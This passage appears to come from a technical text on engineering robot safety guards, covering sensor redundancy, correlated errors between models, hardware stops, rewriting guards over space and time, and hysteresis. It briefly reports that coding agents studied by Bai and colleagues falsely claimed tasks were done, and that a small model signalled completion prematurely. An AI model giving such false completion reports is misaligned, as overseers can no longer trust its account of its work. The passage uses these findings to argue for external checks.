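Adding the scanner causes more false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, the pair does so in 2 per cent if their errors are independent and in 1.7 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. A robot that already makes 36 unnecessary stops an hour could make up to 72. Lowering the camera's detection threshold could also reduce misses, so the scanner is worth adding only if it removes more of them than a lower threshold would for the same number of extra stops.

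Three detectors allow a majority vote, which can reduce both misses and false alarms. With the same rates and independent errors, at least two of the three would miss a worker in 0.7 per cent of encounters and raise a false alarm in 0.03 per cent of checks.

### A weighted vote in a chemistry laboratory

In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) tested a vote of this type at the University of Liverpool. Their robot arm screwed caps onto sample vials and inserted racks into holders. A badly sealed vial could expose people to toxic chemicals, so the behavior tree checked the result of each stage before starting the next.

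The robot has cameras that record colour and depth, a force sensor at the wrist and, for the capping task, touch sensors in the gripper. Each useful sensor has its own trained classifier at each stage. Each classifier outputs success or failure, and a condition node combines the outputs. These conditions act as clearance guards, so the dangerous error is a false SUCCESS.

| Check | Sensor | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on the robot | Accuracy of the vote |
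|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap mounted? | Vision | 98.8% | 88% | 94% |
| | Force | 95% | 96% | |
| | Touch | 85.9% | 82% | |
| Cap fastened? | Force | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| | Touch | 98.3% | 76% | |
| Rack aligned? | Vision | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| | Depth | 99% | 80% | |
| Rack inserted? | Force | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| | Vision | 99% | 90% | |

Most of the classifiers did worse on the robot than on test data. For the mounting check, the researchers shifted the cap by up to 10 millimetres, and the vision classifier had trouble when the cap was almost in the right place. They also attribute its errors to the small training set of 600 images per class. The touch classifier for fastening mistook unsealed vials for sealed ones, partly because of crossed or dirty threads.

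Fakhruldeen and colleagues report that the vote improved on the average of the individual sensors by 11.7 per cent for capping and 3.9 per cent for racks. But a designer who used a single sensor instead of the vote would choose the best one. Compared with the best sensor, the vote was 2 percentage points worse for mounting, 6 points better for fastening, equal for alignment and 3 points worse for insertion.

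None of these differences is conclusive, because each figure comes from about 50 trials. The difference is one trial for mounting and three for fastening. Even a check that was right in all 50 trials could have a true accuracy of about 94 per cent, the figure for the force sensor alone.

The published voting rule returns SUCCESS if

(*v*₁*s*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*s*ₙ) / *N* ≥ 0.5,

where *N* is the number of sensors, *s* is 1 for a report of success and 0 for failure, and *v* is the weight that the researchers gave the sensor. The weights already add up to one, so the division by *N* looks like a mistake. With three sensors, the left side could never exceed one-third, and the mounting check would never return SUCCESS. With two, it would reach 0.5 only if both sensors reported success, which is the AND rule.

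Without the division, if two sensors have unequal weights, the one with the larger weight alone determines the result. If both weights are 0.5, one report of success is enough, which is the wrong rule for a clearance guard. The paper doesn't list the weights, so its 100 per cent result for fastening could have come from any of these rules. A designer who wants both sensors to agree can instead put two conditions in a sequence.

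The robot also attempted the whole capping task 25 times and sealed the vial in 22. In one failure, it used up its permitted attempts. In the other two, the tree registered the vial as sealed when it was not. Two such errors in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent.

These errors are compatible with the perfect score in the separate fastening trials. The tree repeats the check after every quarter-turn of the cap, so the chance of an error grows with each check, as it does with each of the smoothie robot's retries. If a run has eight checks and each has a 1 per cent error rate, about 8 per cent of runs would end too early. In the rack task, 23 of 25 full runs succeeded.

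### Why two detectors miss the same worker

The benefit of a second detector depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its errors and the first detector's, which is rarely zero. Using the same model for both checks helps least. GPT-5, for example, made paired errors on `holding` and `gripper_empty`.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested redundant checks on a task without robots: clicking on a named item in a screenshot. GPT-6.1 missed 23 of 260 items. They obtained a second click for each item and raised an alarm if the two clicks were far apart. A second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of the 23 errors, while a call to Google's Gemini 3.8 exposed 14.

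Part of that advantage came from raising more alarms. Gemini's clicks led to about 37 alarms and the second GPT-6.1 call to 11, and in both cases a little over a third of the alarms were for real errors. At an equal number of alarms, Gemini was still the better check, but by a smaller margin, exposing 9 errors to the second call's 6.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between forecasts from copies of the same language model. *N* forecasters with error correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. If a pair of person detectors had the same error correlation and each had a 5 per cent miss rate, both would miss in 3.5 per cent of encounters.

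Models from different companies can also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, though, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every model's error in the same direction.

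*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after allowing for those similarities. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore not produce two independent checks. A yes-or-no guard has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Its designer needs to know how often both are wrong at once, which the 60 per cent figure does not measure.

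There is less evidence for images. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several small classifiers on the same public pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of classifier. This suggests that a different method can help even with the same training data, although the models were simple and the researchers did not try to make them accurate. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows selected images on which three independently trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

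None of these values transfers directly to a warehouse. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on which models and questions a researcher includes and on what "independent" means. For example, models can look correlated merely because they all fail on questions that are hard for everyone. For a guard, this shared difficulty is part of the risk, since a worker behind a carton is hard for every camera to detect. The designer should therefore run both detectors on the same recorded encounters and count the joint misses. If each detector misses 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 encounters would produce 2 or 3 joint misses with independent errors and about 17 with a correlation of 0.3.

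### Causes that different sensors share

A camera and a laser scanner work on different physical principles, so poor light or grey overalls that make the camera miss a worker may not affect the scanner. But if both are on the front of the robot, a pallet can hide a crouching worker from both. A camera on the ceiling would avoid that blind spot.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Several of these faults can undermine systems that combine sensors. Vibration can shift the sensors relative to one another, so they report the same object in different places. Timing errors can make the software combine measurements from different moments. The effects of faults can also add up, as when a misaligned sensor operates in fog.

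Strong light can disrupt cameras and LiDAR at the same time. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that it overexposed the camera, saturated the LiDAR and significantly increased safety violations. Two sensors are also not always equal checks. In the same tests, safety depended mainly on the LiDAR. A shifted camera rarely caused a safety violation because the system could correct the error with LiDAR data, but a shifted LiDAR was among the most dangerous faults.

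Redundancy can also hide a failure. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If the warehouse camera stops detecting people but the scanner still works, the robot still stops for most workers, so nobody has a reason to inspect the camera. However, the miss rate rises from that of the pair to that of the scanner alone. The software should therefore record each detector's output separately and report when one has detected nothing for an unusually long time.

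### An external check on "task complete"

A separate check can also replace a model's judgement of its own work. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a small language model chooses each action from a short list provided by the current node of a behavior tree. The model also reports whether the task is complete, but the tree does not use that report. The tree moves on only when a separate check confirms the required result, such as one block resting on another.

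To isolate the effect of this check, the researchers replayed the model's scores from 15 saved moments in a block-stacking task. The model's completion signal alone would have ended the task too early at 10 of them, and adding the check prevented all 10 early endings. These were the moments before the robot grasped or placed the block, so the signal apparently indicated completion at every unfinished stage in the set and gave no information about progress.

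In 120 full simulated runs of four manipulation tasks, the model issued eight requests to finish, and the check blocked seven. The robot completed 102 runs, and the other 18 failed because it could not carry out an action. No run ended early on a false report, the error that Bai and colleagues found in coding agents.

Wake and Wagle also gave the model an option to abstain. It rejected 28 of 30 cases in which no available answer was valid, but it chose the right answer in only 17 of 30 cases that had one. They conclude that the model's scores don't reliably measure confidence, which is a reason to put the check outside the model.

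The check was perfect because it read the blocks' positions from the simulator. A real robot would need a camera or a touch sensor to locate them, and the Liverpool trees show that a check based on such sensors can wrongly report success. The experiment therefore shows where to place a check in the tree but doesn't test how well it would work with real perception.

### A stop that does not depend on the tree

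Every check so far runs as part of the robot's software. If the program crashes, or a slow node holds up the tick, a second condition node is as useless as the first. A designer can avoid this by giving a simple sensor direct control over the motors:

```
camera → detector → blackboard → tree → drive command ──┐

AND → motors
laser scanner → "field empty" signal ───────────────────┘
```

A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If something is inside a preset field, the scanner cuts off a signal that the motors need to run. A broken cable also cuts off this signal, so it stops the robot too. The scanner serves as a clearance guard outside the behavior tree, and it doesn't depend on a trained network or on the tree being ticked.

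Infotiv's *Failsafe for the navigation* describes a stop that runs inside the behavior tree. In a simulated warehouse, a condition called StopRobotCondition cancels a pallet truck's journey if the truck hits something or if no camera can find the marker on its roof or body. Stopping when the marker disappears is a sound conservative default. But the tree has to read the signal and cancel the journey, so the stop fails if the tree fails. A contact sensor also reacts only after the truck has touched something, so it protects a person only if the truck is slow and light enough or has a soft bumper that leaves room to stop.

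Infotiv first tried a ready-made Nav2 condition that checks whether a position link exists between camera and marker. In its tests, the node kept returning SUCCESS after the marker disappeared if the link had existed at the start of the journey, so a guard like this confirms only that the cameras could locate the truck at some earlier point.

### An obstacle detector without learning

For faster vehicles, a backup has to detect obstacles at a greater distance. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a car's learned detector with a geometric program that uses LiDAR. The program examines the angle between neighbouring laser points, which is small along flat ground and large where the beam meets an upright surface. It can therefore separate obstacles from road without having learned what either looks like.

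The backup compares the obstacles it detects with the learned detector's list. If the list omits one that the car could hit within the time needed to stop, the backup overrides the driving software and brakes. This amounts to an OR of two detectors, with the second acting from outside the main program.

Because the method is geometric, the researchers could calculate which obstacles it will always detect. At a distance *x*, it detects every obstacle of height *ax* + *b* or more, where *a* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and the program's settings. With the sensor in their main test, it detects every obstacle at least half a metre high within 75 metres. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network that detects people in images.

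The detection distance then gives a maximum safe speed. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *A* the braking rate and *L* the longest delay before braking starts, the speed limit is

√((*AL*)² + 2*AD*) − *AL*.

A warehouse robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and reacts within 0.2 seconds can stop within 1.5 metres from speeds of up to 1.54 metres per second, just above its normal speed. If it waited two seconds for a vision-language model, that limit would fall to 0.65 metres per second.

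Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. An automatic comparison confirmed that the program detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had detected them too, but that the comparison had missed them because 153 had inaccurate labels and the program had split the other 10 into pieces. The result is strong, but it depends partly on the researchers' judgement. The obstacles also come from successive measurements of the same scenes, so they are not 7,565 independent encounters.

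The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away. It would not have covered the woman whom Uber's test vehicle killed in Tempe, because she was crossing the road. But the design does avoid the kind of classification errors made in that crash, because the backup only has to detect that something is there.

### What the safety standards cover

Possenti and colleagues explain that, for road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems whose capabilities are insufficient. A crash in a camera's driver software falls under ISO 26262, while a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognize a crouching person falls under ISO 21448. So does much of the Cruise accident, in which Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Showing that the parts of a guard rarely break therefore addresses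 only the hazards that ISO 26262 covers.

Engineers also need to show why a safety function works. Bansal and colleagues call analysis and verification crucial to certifying safety-critical systems, and break the task into three steps. The designer has to define what counts as detecting an obstacle, list the conditions under which the program is claimed to meet that definition, and prove that it does. A learned detector fails at the last step, no matter how good its test results are.

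*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) goes further, stating that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine learning output. This is a research paper's summary of the standards, and those for a warehouse vehicle may differ from those for a car. If the same rule applied in the warehouse, the learned PersonInZone? check could add protection, but the robot's required stop would have to be triggered by something like the scanner.

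The 2026 paper also tries to relax this rule, because a backup that brakes for every obstacle in view is impractical. In its version, the backup uses a learned lane detector to decide how to respond. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, stops accelerating for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The paper proves that this preserves the original guarantee if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. The backup also may not share an earlier processing step with the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both.

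This definition of independence rules out a link from one function to the other, but not a common cause behind both. In the paper's main test, lane and obstacle detection come from a single driving network that receives the same images and LiDAR data, so a bad input could affect both. Bansal and colleagues accept that if both fail at once, their design is riskier than the original backup, although no riskier than having no backup. They also assume that all sensors work and that the lane estimates are correct.

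### What a simple sensor cannot recognize

A scanner can detect an object 1.2 metres away, but it can't distinguish a worker from a pallet or a hanging sheet of plastic. The robot has to stop for all of them, which brings back the needless stops of a strict ZoneClear? guard. The designer can limit these stops by keeping the scanner's field just long enough for the robot to stop at its current speed. The camera can cover a larger area and slow the robot earlier when it detects a person. If the camera misses someone, the robot approaches faster than it should, but the scanner still stops it.

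A scanner that measures a single plane near the floor also has blind spots. It can miss a load that sticks out above the beam or a hand resting on the floor below it. No scanner can detect a worker completely hidden behind a pallet, and glass or very dark surfaces may reflect too little light. These gaps are easier to list than those of a neural network, so the designer can test for them and change the aisle or the mounting height.

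Many conditions have no simple physical equivalent that a second sensor could measure. A distance sensor, for example, cannot detect whether a vial is sealed, a cup contains coffee or a user is asking for a password. In those cases, the designer can sometimes limit the consequences of a wrong answer instead, such as by keeping vials in a ventilated enclosure or leaving the password out of the model's instructions.

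## Combining detections over space and time

A guard can also combine many detections from one sensor, taken at neighbouring places or on successive ticks, so that a single wrong detection doesn't decide the result. The designer changes only the rule that turns the detections into SUCCESS or FAILURE, and needs no new hardware or training.

### Conditions with the same meaning

Suppose the software divides the warehouse zone into patches of floor, and a worker always covers at least four of them. The conditions "at least one patch is occupied" and "at least four patches are occupied" are then true in the same real situations, and they differ only when the detector makes mistakes. One false report in an empty zone satisfies the first condition but not the second. If a worker covers exactly four patches and the detector misses one, the second condition becomes false while the first stays true.

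Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, use this freedom to make guards more tolerant of detection errors. They write about automated driving, not behavior trees, but the method applies to any guard that combines yes-or-no detections with AND, OR and NOT. Let ι be a statement that holds in every physically possible situation, and let GT(Φ) be the value a guard Φ would have if every detection were correct. Two guards Φ and Φ′ are *world-equivalent* if

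ι ⊨ GT(Φ) ⇔ GT(Φ′).

The two guards always agree when the detections are perfect and ι holds, so the designer can choose whichever is less affected by the real detector's errors. Fränzle and four colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a complex guard can be wrong far less often than the detections it relies on, but they analysed guards without rewriting them.

### Six cells out of fifteen

In Fränzle and Hein's main example, the map in front of a car has 15 cells, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six. "At least *k* cells report an obstacle" therefore means the same for every *k* from 1 to 6. Each cell detects an obstacle 85 per cent of the time and falsely reports one 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the number of false reports on an empty road follows a binomial distribution, so the condition is wrongly true with probability

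Σ C(15, *i*) × 0.2*ⁱ* × 0.8¹⁵⁻*ⁱ*, summed from *i* = *k* to 15.

A similar sum gives the probability of detecting a real obstacle:

| *k* | Reports an obstacle when there is none | Detects one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The best *k* depends on how the guard uses the result. In the paper's driving scenario, the car may swerve into the oncoming lane only if an obstacle blocks its own lane and the oncoming lane is free. A false report of an obstacle would permit a needless, risky manoeuvre, so *k* = 6 suits this condition. With that setting, the check fails to confirm a real obstacle about one time in six, and the car has to use a safer alternative to swerving.

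A condition that triggers a stop needs a low *k*, because missing an obstacle is the dangerous error. With *k* = 1, the condition misses the obstacle in about two checks in a million, but it also stops the vehicle in 96.5 per cent of checks on an empty road. Even with *k* = 3, 60 per cent of those checks give false alarms. No value of *k* produces a usable stop condition from cells this unreliable. If each cell gave false reports only 1 per cent of the time, *k* = 3 would detect 99.5 per cent of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 0.04 per cent of checks. The warehouse robot would still have false alarms on about 15 ticks an hour.

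The other half of the driving guard, "the oncoming lane is free", fails in the same way as a stop with *k* = 1. This condition checks 635 combinations of a cell and an object type, and one report from any of them blocks the manoeuvre. If each combination had a 1 per cent false report rate and errors were independent, the car would recognize an empty lane in only about 1 check in 600.

### Allowing a few missing patches

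The strict ZoneClear? guard, which requires bare floor on all 40 patches of the warehouse zone, has this weakness too. If a worker always covers at least four patches, the designer can allow up to three missing patches without changing what the condition means. Suppose the software recognizes bare floor on 98 per cent of empty patches and mistakes a worker's clothing for floor on 10 per cent of covered ones. For a worker who covers exactly four patches, independent errors give:

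| Missing patches allowed | Empty zone: robot may drive | Worker present: robot may drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 81% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 99% | 19% |

Allowing one missing patch nearly doubles the time the robot is allowed to drive, but makes a miss almost 40 times as likely. The last rule would be much too risky with this detector, although all four rules would be interchangeable with a perfect one.

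These figures depend on two assumptions. The first, the physical assumption behind the rewriting, can fail when an object is only partly inside the monitored area. A worker with one foot in the zone may cover a single patch, and a guard that tolerates one missing patch would then let the robot drive even if the detector made no mistakes. Similarly, if an obstacle covers only three of the car's 15 cells, the rule with *k* = 6 detects it only 34 per cent of the time.

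The second assumption is that errors in different cells are independent. If glare makes all 15 cells report an obstacle at once 20 per cent of the time, the false report rate is 20 per cent for every *k*, so raising *k* from 1 to 6 does not lower it. If grey overalls have the same 10 per cent chance of making the software mistake all four covered patches for floor at once, even the strictest ZoneClear? guard lets the robot drive in about 5 per cent of checks with a worker present. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related in practice and leave calculating the effect to future work.

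They also argue that the benefit grows exponentially on a finer grid. That follows from the binomial formula, but smaller cells lie closer together and are more likely to share an error. Many object detectors make a single decision about a whole person. If the software marks every cell under a "person" box as occupied, and the detector misses the person, all of those cells are left marked as clear, however small they are.

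### Searching for the best rewriting

Designers can also rewrite a guard by starting from its truth table, which lists the guard's output for every combination of detections. This method is more general than counting cells. Some combinations cannot correspond to any real situation, so the designer can choose the output for those rows.

Take a warehouse zone with three patches, where a worker always covers either the left two or the right two. A report from exactly one patch must then contain an error. Suppose each patch misses a worker 5 per cent of the time. The middle and right patches give false reports 2 per cent of the time, and the left one, beside a shiny door, gives them 20 per cent of the time. If the worker stands on either side equally often, the probabilities are:

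| Patches that report something | ZoneClear? should return | Probability in an empty zone | Probability with a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SUCCESS | 76.8% | 0.2% |
| Left only | Free choice | 19.2% | 2.4% |
| Middle only | Free choice | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Right only | Free choice | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Two or three | FAILURE | 0.8% | 91.3% |

Returning SUCCESS for a free row lets the robot drive more often in an empty zone but raises the miss rate. If the miss rate is limited to 3 per cent, the best choice is SUCCESS for "left only" and FAILURE for the other two. The robot may then drive in 96 per cent of checks in an empty zone instead of 77 per cent, and the miss rate is 2.6 per cent. A rule that only counted reports would treat the three patches alike and could not account for the left one often being wrong.

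Fränzle and Hein write this search as an *integer program*, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each free row gets a variable *x* that is 1 for SUCCESS and 0 for FAILURE:

```
Maximize     true-positive rate of the guard
Subject to   false-positive rate of the guard ≤ θ
             each x is 0 or 1
```

A false positive here means the guard permits the manoeuvre when it shouldn't, and θ is the highest acceptable false positive rate. Both rates are sums of the *x* values, each multiplied by a fixed probability, so standard software can solve the problem. If there is no solution, no rewriting can meet the limit. In the warehouse example, a limit of 0.1 per cent is impossible because the first row alone exceeds it.

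The truth table doubles in size with every added detection. It has 32,768 rows for 15 cells and about a trillion for 40 patches. Fränzle and Hein consider the method impractical for considerably more than 20 detections. When cells have equal error rates, grouping rows by the number of reports makes the program much smaller.

Fränzle and Hein reported no experimental results because the implementation, a student project, was unfinished. Neither the publication list of Fränzle's research group at the University of Oldenburg nor his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, which has entries up to 2026, contains a later title about rewriting guards. The gains therefore remain calculations from assumed error rates.

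### Three of the last five ticks

The same reasoning works over time, because a worker who enters the zone usually stays for many ticks. The designer could make PersonInZone? return SUCCESS when the detector has reported a person on at least three of the last five ticks. If it detects a worker on 90 per cent of ticks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent, independent errors give

detection: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1 per cent
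false alarm: 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 1 in 100,000.

The rule raises the detection rate and cuts the false alarm rate a thousandfold. The robot would stop needlessly less than once every two and a half hours on average, instead of on 360 ticks an hour.

Requiring three detections in a row lowers the false alarm rate to about one in a million, but the guard then detects only 87 per cent of workers within five ticks, because a single miss restarts the count. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes security software that waits for a detection to persist over several consecutive frames and reports far fewer false alarms with little loss of sensitivity.

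A strict rule can also cause many missed detections. The system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* accepts a temporary speed limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 consecutive frames and reading the same number in 80 per cent of them. It raised one false alarm in 35 minutes of driving but recognized only 21 of 39 signs, because its readings were unstable in fog and night-time rain.

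### What the delay costs in metres

Unlike the rewritings over space, a rule over several ticks changes the guard's meaning slightly. Even with a perfect detector, "three of the last five" becomes true two ticks after the worker enters. With the 90 per cent detector, the probability that the guard has responded is:

| Tick after the worker enters | One detection is enough | Three of the last five | Distance driven since the first tick |
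|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 0 m |
| 2 | 99% | 0% | 0.15 m |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 0.30 m |
| 4 | 99.99% | 95% | 0.45 m |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99.1% | 0.60 m |

When a worker steps out 1.5 metres ahead and the robot must start braking within two ticks, the three-of-five guard always responds too late. To leave time for all five ticks, the robot would have to slow from 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second wherever somebody could step out that close.

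Longer windows add more delay. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) takes a majority vote over 50 frames, which removes isolated errors caused by blur or poor lighting. At the warehouse robot's tick rate, 26 frames would have to show the worker before the vote changed, and the robot would travel 3.75 metres between the first and the last of them.

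Safety laser scanners involve the same choice. According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a scanner must by default detect an object on two successive sweeps before it responds, and the user can raise that number if dust, welding sparks or vibration cause false alarms. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists a response time that rises from 60 milliseconds for two scans to 480 milliseconds for 16.

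Engineers have to allow for this delay when they set the size of the protected area. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the formula

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C* + *A*,

where *S* is the safety distance, *K* the approach speed, *T* the total time for the scanner to respond and the machine to stop, and *C* and *A* are further allowances. At 1.5 metres per second, going from two scans to 16 adds 63 centimetres. The robot then has to stop for objects farther away, so a filter meant to prevent needless stops can cause new ones in a narrow aisle.

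### When errors persist

The three-of-five rule removes errors that last one or two ticks. If a coat on a hook looks like a person for two seconds, the rule delays the false alarm by 0.2 seconds but doesn't prevent it. If all the detector's false alarms last that long, the rate stays at 1 per cent of ticks, a thousand times the rate for independent errors. The rule also can't correct a missed detection when a carton hides a worker for the whole encounter.

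Extra frames can add little. When the monitor for missed objects in *TRIM* used eight frames instead of one, its false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection fell only from 83 to 77 per cent. That monitor is a trained network, not a counting rule, but it too would have benefited more if the errors had been independent from frame to frame.

A later paper, *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026), separates the two kinds of error for numerical measurements. It describes a runtime monitor for an industrial robot that must stay out of part of a factory and estimates its position from its acceleration. The monitor models a constant calibration error separately from the random error in each measurement. It calculates the range of possible positions and raises an alarm if more than 1 per cent of that range lies beyond the boundary. This requires known limits on both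 errors, which a designer can get for an accelerometer but not for a network that sometimes fails to recognize people.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

With a single threshold of 0.50, scores of 0.56, 0.53 and 0.47 release the brakes on the third tick. The designer can prevent this flicker with one threshold for switching the hazard on and a lower one for switching it off, an arrangement that engineers call *hysteresis*:

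```
score 0.50 or more     person_in_zone = true
score below 0.30       person_in_zone = false
anything in between    keep the previous value
```

The robot would now stay stopped on the third tick. The starting value should be "true", because a score of 0.40 on the first tick would otherwise leave the guard at "false".

The roadwork system switches on when its score passes 0.70 and off when it falls below 0.45. Adding these thresholds to its earlier checks cut false alarms from 7.8 to 5.1 an hour. Smoothing the score, with a weight of 0.3 on the new frame and 0.7 on the previous smoothed value, cut them further to 4.2. But if the raw score jumps from 0 to 0.9, the smoothed score takes five frames to pass 0.70. If the raw score then drops back to 0, the smoothed score falls below 0.45 in two. Switching on more slowly than off may be acceptable in a system that warns drivers of roadworks,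 but a guard that protects people should respond quickly when a hazard appears and slowly when it disappears.

The warehouse robot could stop after a single detection and restart only after five clear ticks in a row. In a three-second encounter where each tick has an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, this cuts the chance that the stopped robot releases its brakes too early from 96 per cent to about 1 in 4,000, without delaying the first stop. However, every false alarm then lasts at least half a second. Keyence's scanners similarly take 125 milliseconds longer to restore the signal than to cut it.

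Hysteresis can also keep the robot stopped when no one is in the zone. If a worker triggers the stop and then leaves, a coat in the zone that scores 0.35 will hold `person_in_zone` at "true" indefinitely. The tree should then keep the brakes on and call staff after a set time.

### When an object's class changes

A filter over time has to group detections of the same object. Suppose the network labels a worker carrying a box "person", "carton", "carton", "person" and "carton" on five successive ticks. A guard that counts only "person" labels counts two detections and lets the robot drive, although the network detected something in the same place every time. If the software also starts a new record whenever the label changes, no record contains more than two detections. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe lost its evidence of a pedestrian's movement in this way.

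The designer can avoid the problem by counting detections by location and keeping an object's history when its label changes. Fränzle and Hein's obstacle condition also ignores the exact object type, so a car that mistakes a tyre for a waste bin still registers an obstacle. The PersonInZone? guard could count every object that might be a person, including moving cartons. It would then trigger a stop for some cartons on trolleys, but a label change would no longer erase the evidence that something was approaching.
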